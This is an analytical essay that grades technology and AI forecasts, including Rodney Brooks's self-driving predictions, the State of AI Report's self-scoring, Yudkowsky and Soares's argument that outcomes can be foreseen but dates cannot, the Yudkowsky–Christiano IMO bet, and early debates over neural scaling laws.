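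It's doubtful that Brooks should get a green mark for this prediction. He predicted something "beyond deep learning" (quoted in New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs*, 2024), and language models are a form of deep learning. He describes them as built on the same sort of networks, with more layers. A strict grader would say that nothing beyond deep learning has arrived, and that he has until the end of 2027.

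Brooks sometimes grades himself strictly. In January 2024 he gave himself only half credit for his prediction about a conversational agent, because ChatGPT could talk without falling into obvious patterns but retained nothing beyond its recent text. Two years later he still marked the prediction as too optimistic, although chatbots could by then draw on a user's earlier conversations and many graders would have marked it correct.

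### Whether a Waymo is driverless

Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let riders choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not mark himself wrong, and that month he introduced a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take much longer but are not what everyone had expected.

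Brooks objects that Waymo's cars depend on help from people whom passengers don't see, which he thinks a level 4 car shouldn't need. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions. A month earlier, Brooks had stood in front of a Waymo three times to stop it from squeezing past a delivery truck outside his house, where a pallet was sticking out. He inferred from the way it turned round that a person had redirected it.

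On the opposing reading, a driver is someone who drives, and a Waymo on the road doesn't have one. Remote staff advise the car on request, but the car steers and brakes itself. Brooks concedes that this differs from a driver taking back the wheel. His 2018 prediction did not mention remote help, so a neutral judge with only the original wording would probably mark it wrong. Some other sceptics use "driverless" more loosely. Marcus's *25 AI Predictions for 2025* uses "truly driverless" to mean that "no human is required to attend to traffic", and predicts that such cars will *continue* to be limited to a modest number of cities, which implies that they were already in use.

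Brooks is right that the amount of human help matters, because a taxi company that needs nearly as many remote staff as cars has saved little money. But he never said how much help would be too much. He believes that the cars request help every few miles, and the companies don't publish the rate. If the rate fell to once in 10,000 miles, he could still say that the cars were not truly driverless. If he had set a limit in 2018, such as one request per 1,000 miles, anyone with the data could have checked whether the cars met it.

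In July 2026, Brooks relaxed his rule against counting services with remote operators, but only for his prediction about 50 cities, because the world had "changed out from under" him (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). The change makes that prediction easier to refute, but he still expects to be right. The same Waymo service now counts as a driverless taxi in the forecast for 2028 but not in the one for 2032, where counting it would lose him a point.

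### Winning when nothing happens

Brooks's three tables, one of them about space travel, contain 36 no-earlier-than dates, six predictions marked "not in my lifetime" and only ten deadlines. If none of the events ever happened, he would be right about 42 of the 52. For example, he predicted that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. That was correct, but the same prediction with the year 2100 would also be correct so far. Brooks is aware of this problem and has said that he may recolour green dates light blue if the event still hasn't happened years later.

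A no-earlier-than claim is informative when other people expected the event sooner. Most of the industry expected self-driving cars sooner than Brooks did, and some of them were spending billions of dollars on that expectation. Brooks disagreed publicly and was right, which is good evidence of skill. The evidence is weaker than one would think from the number of green marks, because most of the car predictions depend on how quickly one technology matured. Few people expected some of the other things he ruled out, such as machines that carry private cars underground from one part of a city to another at over 100 miles an hour, so those predictions are less informative.

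His forecasts that something would happen by a given year are a better test, because they fail if nothing happens. Six can now be judged, leaving aside three about when people would start reporting the limits of deep learning. He was right about the next big thing, if language models count, and about two crewed flights by private American companies. He was wrong about the conversational agent, a second company's flight to orbit, which came two years late, and weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026. Getting half right is respectable for forecasts made years ahead, but six cases are too few to show much.

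The taxi predictions provide more evidence if one counts services with remote help, which Brooks does not. General Motors' Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, at night and only in good weather, much like the service he had predicted for no earlier than 2021. Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, which he had predicted for no earlier than 2025. Both dates were a year before the event, which is nearly as accurate as a no-earlier-than date can be. But counting these services also means that he was eight years too pessimistic about taxis without fixed stops, and that he got the order wrong, since those arrived before the ten cities did. On his own stricter reading, he has made no mistake about taxis, but none of the taxi services he predicted has arrived, so his record can't be distinguished from that of someone who thinks driverless taxis will never work.

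The evidence suggests that Brooks is good at judging how slowly physical technology spreads. He attributes this to the 42 years he had spent watching AI and robotics by the time he made his list. There is less evidence that he can foresee fast progress, in AI or elsewhere. The surprise he discusses at most length in January 2026 is the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 when he made his list to 582 eight years later.

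### Seven early verdicts and five newer predictions

In July 2026 Brooks scored seven of his predictions before their dates, so that he could drop the long tables from his yearly updates. He counted the one about weekly tourist flights as wrong and the other six as right. Each of those six said that something would happen no earlier than 2027 or 2028. Most of them are safe. Electric cars will not reach 30% of US sales by the end of December, and no robot is close to lifting old people out of bed and helping them wash.

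Brooks's prediction about 50 cities is less certain than he thought. He argued that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to grow fivefold in 2027, which he couldn't imagine. But Waymo had tripled to 15 cities by October, so it would need to grow by a factor of only about 3.3 in 2027. The count also depends on whether suburbs are counted separately. Waymo operates in Mesa and Chandler, which are suburbs of Phoenix but are also among the 100 biggest US cities. Brooks will probably still be right, but he could have waited until 2028 to judge the prediction.

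His tables have 19 predictions left, with dates from 2030 onwards. He will also track five newer ones, which he posted on social media in March 2025 and repeated in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (Brooks):

- The successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly, and will matter most for materials and physics.
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and "No one else matters."
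- The hands of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to be near people unless they get new kinds of mechanical systems.
- Researchers will find promising alternatives to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner will emerge by 2036.
- Language models that can explain which data led to an answer will be key to using them well, and companies will compete over ways to keep the models "boxed in".

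Brooks calls these predictions "directional" because they are about whether things will happen, not when. They all have an end date of 1 January 2036, so they are also date-specific in the sense used here. But they mostly lack a way to tell who was right. For example, he writes that robot hands may improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic, so it's hard to say what he would accept as a refutation.

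The prediction about Waymo and Zoox is the easiest to test and already looks doubtful. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service, but in November Tesla overtook Waymo in the number of vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas. Registered vehicles are not necessarily carrying passengers, and Waymo is still far ahead in rides, but Tesla's progress seems to count against the prediction.

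### One-year forecasts and credit for direction

The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Most are predictions that something will happen, unlike most of Brooks's. The next edition grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. Of the 69 predictions graded up to 2026, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

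The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and publishes a reason for each verdict. It argues that 50% is the wrong benchmark because most of its predictions are of unlikely events, such as a particular company deal collapsing. This is reasonable, but the report doesn't give the base rates that would show how unlikely they are. Some of its best calls were also predictions that little would happen. The report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) includes one that governments would make limited progress on global AI rules beyond voluntary commitments.

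A partial is a prediction that was "directionally right" but failed a specific condition. The treatment of partials makes a large difference in some years:

| Year of forecast | Only hits count | Partials count half | Partials count in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| 2024 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 48% | 57% | 67% |

Only two of the ten 2025 forecasts were hits, easily the worst result if only hits count. With half credit, the 2025 forecasts score higher than those of 2018, and with full credit they equal those of 2024.

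Half credit also lets a forecaster who always combines a safe trend with an unlikely detail score 50% without a single hit. One of the 2025 predictions was that opposition to data centres would take the United States by storm *and* sway certain elections in 2026. The opposition became a campaign issue, but nobody yet knew its effect on the election results when the 2026 report came out, so the report graded the prediction as a partial.

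Half credit is far too generous for a forecast that gets only a very likely trend right. Suppose the complete forecast had a 10% base rate and the trend alone had a 90% base rate. A complete hit would then be worth 3.3 bits of information and the trend alone 0.15 bits. Half credit would be 1.7 bits, about eleven times too much. If the trend had a 50% base rate instead, it would be worth 1 bit, and half credit would be much closer to fair.

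The authors say the common problem in their misses was "timing, more than direction." In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That did not happen in time, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. That also came true, but too late to count.

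The authors also made errors unrelated to timing. They predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, and it didn't. They say they sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company, as in a prediction about Apple running AI on its devices. In their analysis of forecasts up to 2024, they scored 75% on what companies would do with AI, counting partly correct forecasts as half, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics.

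The paper does not improve its score by counting predictions that came true late. It argues that a one-year deadline should count against predictions that are too early, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That goes a little too far, since an undated claim that something is impossible can still be refuted. But the paper is right to treat late arrivals as misses. If they counted as successes, the score would keep rising for as long as anyone kept checking, as Kurzweil's would. A forecaster who wants credit for being nearly on time could name a second, later date in advance and report both scores.

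## The argument that the outcome can be foreseen but not its date

Some people who are sure that AI will surpass human intelligence refuse to say when. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that became MIRI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that people can rarely predict a major technology's arrival with confidence more than a year or two ahead. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page of the book's website titled *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they write that there are "easy calls and hard calls", and that the date is a hard call.

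The fire alarm in the 2017 title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. A fire alarm lets everyone leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could always argue about what each sign meant. His prediction has held up fairly well, judging by Aaronson's complaint that people keep picking a new sign to wait for.

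The book makes two main easy calls. One is that someone will eventually build superintelligence, an AI far better than any person at almost every mental task. The other is that if anyone builds it soon with present methods, everyone will die. Only the first is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The second is conditional and could be false even if the first is true.

### The argument in steps

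Put together, the essay and the book argue roughly as follows:

1. If physics allows a technology and people keep trying to build it, someone eventually will.
2. Physics allows machines that think better than people.
3. People are trying to build them, and will continue unless someone stops them.
4. So, unless someone stops them, such machines will eventually exist.
5. The date depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and only the few people closest to making them can see how near they are.
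6. To everyone else, a technology two years away looks much like one fifty years away.
7. So hardly anyone can date these machines with confidence more than a year or two ahead.
8. Preparing for them may take longer than that.
9. So people should start preparing without waiting for a date.

Part of Yudkowsky's case for the sixth step is that tools improve. He estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years before. In his view, researchers who judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels today ignore the tools they will have later.

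He also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers: putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50 or 60%. Programs passed 80% in 2019, so the second forecast seems to have held, but by less than a year.

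Yudkowsky called the two-year problem hard and the ten-year problem "laughably hard". That is too strong for narrow tasks. The researchers surveyed in 2016 got the overall speed of progress about right over six years, and Kurzweil's chess prediction came true by its deadline. But forecasters could extrapolate from chess ratings, and there is no agreed rating for general intelligence.

### The Wright brothers and Szilard

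Yudkowsky writes that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. The book's website gives the figure as a thousand years. Both figures come from later recollections, and Wilbur himself said fifty when he told the story in a 1908 speech. Both forecasts were badly wrong, since the brothers flew in December 1903. But Wilbur was right about the outcome, having written to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 that he was convinced human flight was possible. By late 1902 the brothers had a glider they could control and were planning a powered machine, so they could foresee the date about a year ahead, much as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest.

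The website also says that the *New York Times* "confidently asserted" in 1903 that flight would take a million years. The article gave an estimate of one to ten million years, based on how long birds took to evolve wings. It reads more like mockery of the inventors than a forecast, though its author clearly did not expect anyone to fly two months later.

The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, the same year Ernest Rutherford called energy from atoms "moonshine". In 1939 he helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Szilard could not have told Roosevelt that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. But the letter did give a rough timing for a chain reaction, calling it almost certain "in the immediate future". It also expressed less confidence in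 the bomb than the example implies, describing powerful bombs as conceivable but "much less certain".

Other physicists also found the endpoint hard to predict. Yudkowsky notes that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Fermi was wrong about whether it would happen, as well as when. In December 1938, after years of failed experiments, Szilard himself wrote to the British Admiralty to drop his patent on the chain reaction. He changed his mind only when he heard that German chemists had split uranium.

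Both cases support the claim that dates are hard to foresee. They are weaker evidence that outcomes are easy to foresee, because Yudkowsky and Soares picked technologies they knew had arrived. A fairer test would be to list everything that well-informed people in 1950 thought physically possible and worth building, and count how much of it exists. The list would include commercial fusion power, which does not exist yet.

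### Many routes, one result

The book says that "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints", as quoted in the online review *Book Review*. It illustrates this mainly with an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can predict where each molecule will go, but the ice will melt, because almost every path leads to the same result.

Suppose there are five possible routes to a machine smarter than people, and each has an even chance of ever working. If they succeed or fail independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one works. A forecaster could then be confident that such a machine will be built without knowing which route will produce it. Predicting the date would require knowing which route will succeed first and how long each of its steps will take.

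A date can sometimes be forecast even when many uncertain steps lead up to it. Suppose a route has ten steps, each equally likely to take any time from one to five years. The total could be anything from 10 to 50 years, but if the step times are unrelated, the long and short ones mostly cancel out, and there is a 90% chance that the total falls between about 24 and 36 years. If a single cause, such as a shortage of money, speeds up or slows down all the steps together, the 90% range widens to between 12 and 48 years. The date is even harder to forecast if one step needs a new idea or if forecasters don't know that the step exists.

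The same problem can affect the endpoint. The 97% figure depends on the five routes being independent. If they all share an obstacle that has a 50% chance of being insurmountable, the chance that at least one works is at most 50%.

The ice cube is also an odd example, because a physicist can estimate its melting time. People know what happens to ice cubes from well-tested laws and many earlier ice cubes, but there are no such laws or earlier cases for superintelligence. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, likes the passage but objects that the comparison with physics implies a "natural law" level of confidence. He agrees that artificial minds will eventually greatly exceed human ones, but is less persuaded that they will certainly decide to defeat us. The book itself admits that easy calls can fail. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna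 Vulović would die when her plane broke up at about 10,000 metres, but she survived.

### When knowing the endpoint doesn't help

The predicted outcome may never happen, either because of an obstacle nobody has noticed or because people stop trying. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop AI from advancing. If such an agreement lasted, nobody would build superintelligence, but this would not refute their forecast, which assumes that nobody intervenes.

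The outcome may also come too late to matter to anyone who hears the forecast. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines in the 1480s. He was right that people could build one, but they took about 400 years to do it.

The ninth step of the argument therefore needs another premise, that there is a reasonable chance of the machines arriving soon enough for today's preparations to be useful. The book's website rightly says that not knowing when AI is coming doesn't mean it is far off, but nor does it mean that AI is close. The website also describes how forecasters on Metaculus kept moving their dates for general AI closer, and says that people should react soon. Those shifting forecasts are evidence about timing, and anyone who uses them to argue for urgency is making at least a rough forecast of the date.

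The chance of an early date doesn't have to be high to matter. As Szilard later told the story, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", meaning about 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it.

Past forecasts of disaster are a reason for some caution. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) examines why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilization. It says each prediction must be judged on its own reasoning, but suggests that their number points to a common pattern. This counts more against the book's claim about extinction than against its claim that someone will build superintelligence.

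AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that the shortest-range predictions are the first to fail, so failed dates for AI are weak evidence against the predicted outcome.

### Forecasts that cannot lose

A forecast that someone will eventually build superintelligence can never be proved wrong, because it sets no deadline. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's case for extinction has a similar problem. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about the systems that come before it. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, and that they explain each new result as compatible with what they already believed. Barnett and his colleagues run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer.

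One reply is that people can test a forecast only against a rival forecast. People who expected AGI this century have been making risky predictions compared with those who thought it was impossible. But those who also expect a catastrophe make the same near-term predictions as those who expect AGI without one, so for now neither group can prove the other wrong. This reply works well against the claim that the directional forecast was always empty, because most people in the early 2000s would have bet against it. Those who made it deserve some credit, given what has happened since.

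But some forecasts are harder to get wrong than others. If one person says that AI progress will stop before 2030, another says that it won't, and a third says that it might or might not, only the third can't be wrong. People who believe that the near future is very hard to predict often make the third kind of forecast. Their belief may be correct, but such forecasts make it difficult for others to tell whether they understand AI better than other people do.

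### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky used to give dates. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, collected several of his old predictions to argue that people should not give his views on AI risk special weight. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010", but it did not. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but the team built no such AI.

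These failures illustrate his later view that dates are hard to predict, and he may have learned from them. But they count against his judgement in general, because he was confident about a particular technology and a particular route and was wrong about both. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he described a small team that would have a few deep insights and build an AI "in a box in a basement", which would then rapidly improve itself. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data. Garfinkel thinks progress since then fits Hanson's view better, though he adds that Hanson also praised a project that now looks like a dead end.

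Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who break new ground will always get some things wrong, and that most people with cleaner records had never made big claims. He said he would follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than almost anyone else's, while allowing for overconfidence. Garfinkel replied that original thinking and giving reliable probabilities are different skills.

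Some defenders compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad high school essay. Garfinkel rejected the comparison in his later reflections on the post, because few teenagers start an organization and spend years working on it based on an essay. He conceded that he had not shown how to weigh these mistakes against Yudkowsky's contributions.

The two men's positions are compatible for the purpose of judging forecasts of direction and date. Yudkowsky took the possibility of AGI seriously long before most people, but the dates he gave were wrong.

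### Christiano asks for predictions

In late 2021 Yudkowsky had a long written argument with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. Both expected AI to become extremely powerful and thought it might be very dangerous. Christiano expected it to transform the economy fairly smoothly, with large, visible effects before it surpassed people. Yudkowsky expected little economic change until a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

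Christiano offered to bet on almost any topic in AI, science or technology. He was tired of hearing that events such as the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, had counted against his view. He argued that if Yudkowsky understood AI better, the difference should show up somewhere in the next few years. He added that if Yudkowsky's view had no consequences anyone could check before the final outcome, it had no record of success either.

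Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano would both forecast the near future by extending existing trends, so they might not disagree about much. He thought trends could continue or break, and that somebody could always find a smooth line afterwards. He said that even when a measure such as a language model's prediction error improved smoothly, nobody knew at what level a new ability would appear. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict revenue, jobs or benchmark scores, and that Yudkowsky could suggest something better.

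They did find some disagreements. Yudkowsky thought several events were more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before AI ends the world, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. These would take a long time to settle, but mathematics provided a quicker test.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading high school contest, in 2024. Christiano gave that about a 1% chance. For the end of 2025, Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", and Christiano initially said less than 4%. He raised this to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, because in some years contestants could win gold by solving only four of the six problems. In early 2022 he published the terms of their bet, which was for "epistemic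 credit" rather than money, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Math Olympiad, enough for gold. Christiano and Yudkowsky had not made clear whether their deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year. Christiano asked for the stricter reading in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on a prediction market. The AI systems met both deadlines, and he confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

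| | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of gold | 16% | 8% |
| Brier score, given that AI won gold | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Logarithmic score, given that AI won gold | 2.6 bits | 3.6 bits |
| Logarithmic score if AI had not won | 0.25 bits | 0.12 bits |

Yudkowsky finished one bit ahead, as Christiano had calculated in advance. If AI had not won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit. Both scored poorly because they had thought gold unlikely. Superforecasters in a tournament gave gold an even lower chance. Some commenters on Christiano's post did better. One said 30%, which would have beaten Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits, and another reported betting the market down from 58% to 40%.

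Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by 2025. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for this. Christiano turned out to be right, partly because of how he defined the hardest problem. He counted problem 6 unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five of the human contestants solved completely, but failed problem 3. AlphaProof also took far longer than the contest allows. In 2025 neither of the two gold-medal systems solved problem 6.

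Christiano had written beforehand that if he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden leap from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take the loss as evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. He did not expect to learn much about whether progress follows trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend and little investment. He called the bet a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

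One bit is not much evidence for settling a disagreement this large. In the earlier discussion, Christiano calculated that if he gave an event a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 12%, Christiano would have to win eight such bets in a row to double the odds in his favour.

AI's path to gold was also less sudden than the result. In 2024, AI systems scored at silver-medal level, one point short of gold. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written before the 2025 contest, described the baseline as already high. So gold was hard to foresee four years ahead and fairly easy one year ahead. That fits Yudkowsky's claim about how far ahead people can predict, but the progress wasn't the sudden leap he expects for AI as a whole. AI also became a large industry before anyone built superintelligence, as Christiano had expected. The bet supports Yudkowsky's view of how surprising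 AI can be, but it doesn't settle which of them is right about how it will end.

### Planning without a date

Yudkowsky has called naming particular years a harmful habit, though he has also said that a well-known estimate put the arrival of AGI too late. In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people should have broad timelines, with their probability spread over many years, rather than short or long ones. He thinks nobody should be confident in a narrow range when informed people disagree as much as they do.

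Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years. A planner who prepared only for the median year would ignore the rest of that range.

He warns against two mistakes. One is to choose whichever date is most convenient because the experts can't rule it out. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town beside it shouldn't plan as if it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty goes away, which probably won't happen until it is too late to act carefully. He agrees with Yudkowsky on this.

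But Ord also thinks that people working on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or training students. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035 or later, the leading companies and governments may be different and public opinion about AI much stronger, so plans that depend on today's circumstances will be worth less.

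Some people reply that early dates deserve more weight than their probability suggests. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have prepared, the danger may be greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like the present one. Work aimed at early dates is often useful later too, while a project that takes ten years is of little use if AI arrives in three. Ord partly agrees: he wants governments and academics to prepare more for an early arrival, but suspects that specialists already do this enough or too much.

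The disagreement is partly about how likely AI is to arrive early. Suppose the chance of an early arrival is 20%, and work on that case does three times as much good as work on a later one. The early case accounts for 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 of the expected value and the later case for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early case should get about 43% of the attention. If the chance were 50%, which some of Ord's critics think is closer to the truth, its share would be 75%. The planner needs a probability that AI will come early, but still doesn't need to name a year. Other people can score that probability once the early period has passed.

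## Whether larger models would keep improving: predictions from 2018 to 2022

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Between 2018 and 2022, many researchers were still arguing about the more basic question of whether neural networks would keep improving if people just made them bigger and trained them for longer. Hardly anyone on either side gave a date for their predictions.

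### The case for scale

Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* and concluded that general methods that use computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), argued that building human knowledge into a program helps for a while, but that within a few years a simpler method with far more computing power overtakes it. He named search and learning as the two methods that can use almost unlimited computation.

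The word "ultimately" makes Sutton's claim hard to refute. In a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, programs with hand-written rules beat the best neural networks by about three to one, but Sutton could reply that the networks would win later.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how the performance of language models depends on size, data and computing power. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and found that performance improved smoothly with all three. They wrote that "larger models will continue to perform better" and that "Big models may be more important than big data."

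Four months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern admitted having wrongly expected the gains to be fading by that size. The essay defends a "strong scaling hypothesis", which is that if people "simply train ever larger NNs" (neural networks), more sophisticated behaviour will emerge by itself. More narrowly, Gwern predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be affordable and useful, and that models would solve tests of common sense such as WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style pronoun puzzles, by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. Gwern also expected few organisations to change their research plans because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race.

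### How the scaling law works

Kaplan and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text. The model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is the average logarithmic score of these forecasts over many tokens, and lower is better.

They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found the lowest loss that each amount of computing power could buy. When they plotted loss against computing power, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

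L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power. The exponent has held up well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares published results and finds that nearly all the exponents are close to 0.05 when researchers fit this simple formula.

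There is no date in the formula. It is a conditional forecast: if someone trains a model with this much computing power, and divides it well between model size and data, the loss will be about this low. To get a date, a forecaster must also predict how fast the computing power used in training will grow:

| Growth in computing power | Time to cut the loss by 11% | Time to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
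| 4 times a year | 1.7 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 2.5 years | 15 years |

Someone who expected the faster growth rate would be wrong about the halving date by five years if growth followed the slower rate, even if the law were exactly right. The growth rate depends on budgets, chip factories and power supplies, which the experiments did not measure.

The simple formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Later versions add a floor that the loss can't go below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the law as a local description of the data, not a universal theorem. In one widely used fit, ten times the computing power removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. If the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.0, the loss falls to 1.91, a drop of only 4.5%. The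 11% figure thus becomes too optimistic as models approach the floor.

A lower loss also has to translate into something people want. Gwern argued that it would, because a model first learns easy patterns, such as spelling and common phrases, and the errors that remain are in passages where prediction requires facts, logic or an understanding of people. These errors hardly affect the average loss. A model that guesses randomly between "he" and "she" has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always chooses correctly, though any reader would notice the difference. Small late improvements in loss could therefore matter a great deal.

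This argument can't be used to predict which abilities will arrive at which loss. Gwern extended GPT-3's curve to a model with a thousand times the computing power, got a loss of 1.24, down from 1.73, asked what such a model could do, and answered "I don't know." Measured in the same unit, GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than its predecessor's. Gwern mistakenly thought it had halved, after comparing a figure in bits with one in nats, a larger unit.

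### What the sceptics predicted

The psychologist Gary Marcus was the best-known critic. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, lists ten problems with the technique, including its need for huge amounts of data, its poor grasp of cause and effect, and answers that "often cannot be fully trusted". Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they are mostly descriptions of the technology in 2018. But the paper also contains at least three forecasts:

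- Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall".
- Common-sense problems "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for". His examples included whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.
- Deep learning will need other techniques alongside it to reach AGI. Marcus suggested combining it with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules and variables of the kind ordinary software uses.

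The third forecast rested partly on a 1997 experiment in which Marcus trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14, for example. Adding more units or layers did not help. He concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them, and he thought the networks of 2018 had the same weakness.

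Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several. He also proposed some tests, such as answering open-ended questions about any video, passing eighth-grade science exams, and having a robot build IKEA shelves from the instructions. These are easier to check than his forecast of a wall, which had no date or measurement. He wrote that he had already anticipated the wall in 2012, and without a deadline the forecast is as hard to refute as one that AI will "eventually" arrive.

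Four years later, he was more specific in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits". He cited research in which larger models improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than on other measures, and a Google paper that, by his summary, found larger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. He also argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding, and that the scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had.

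Another sceptical forecast, the 2021 forum post *larger language models may disappoint you*, was more pessimistic about reasoning. It predicted that people would make wonderful things with bigger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Their abstract reasoning would improve superficially, stay weak compared with their other abilities, and lead to little.

Both sides predicted that larger models would bring diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their own scaling law implied diminishing returns, that it must eventually break down, and that someone should check whether a lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks. Evidence of such returns therefore can't settle the dispute, which was about whether they would still be worth having.

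### Bigger models or more data

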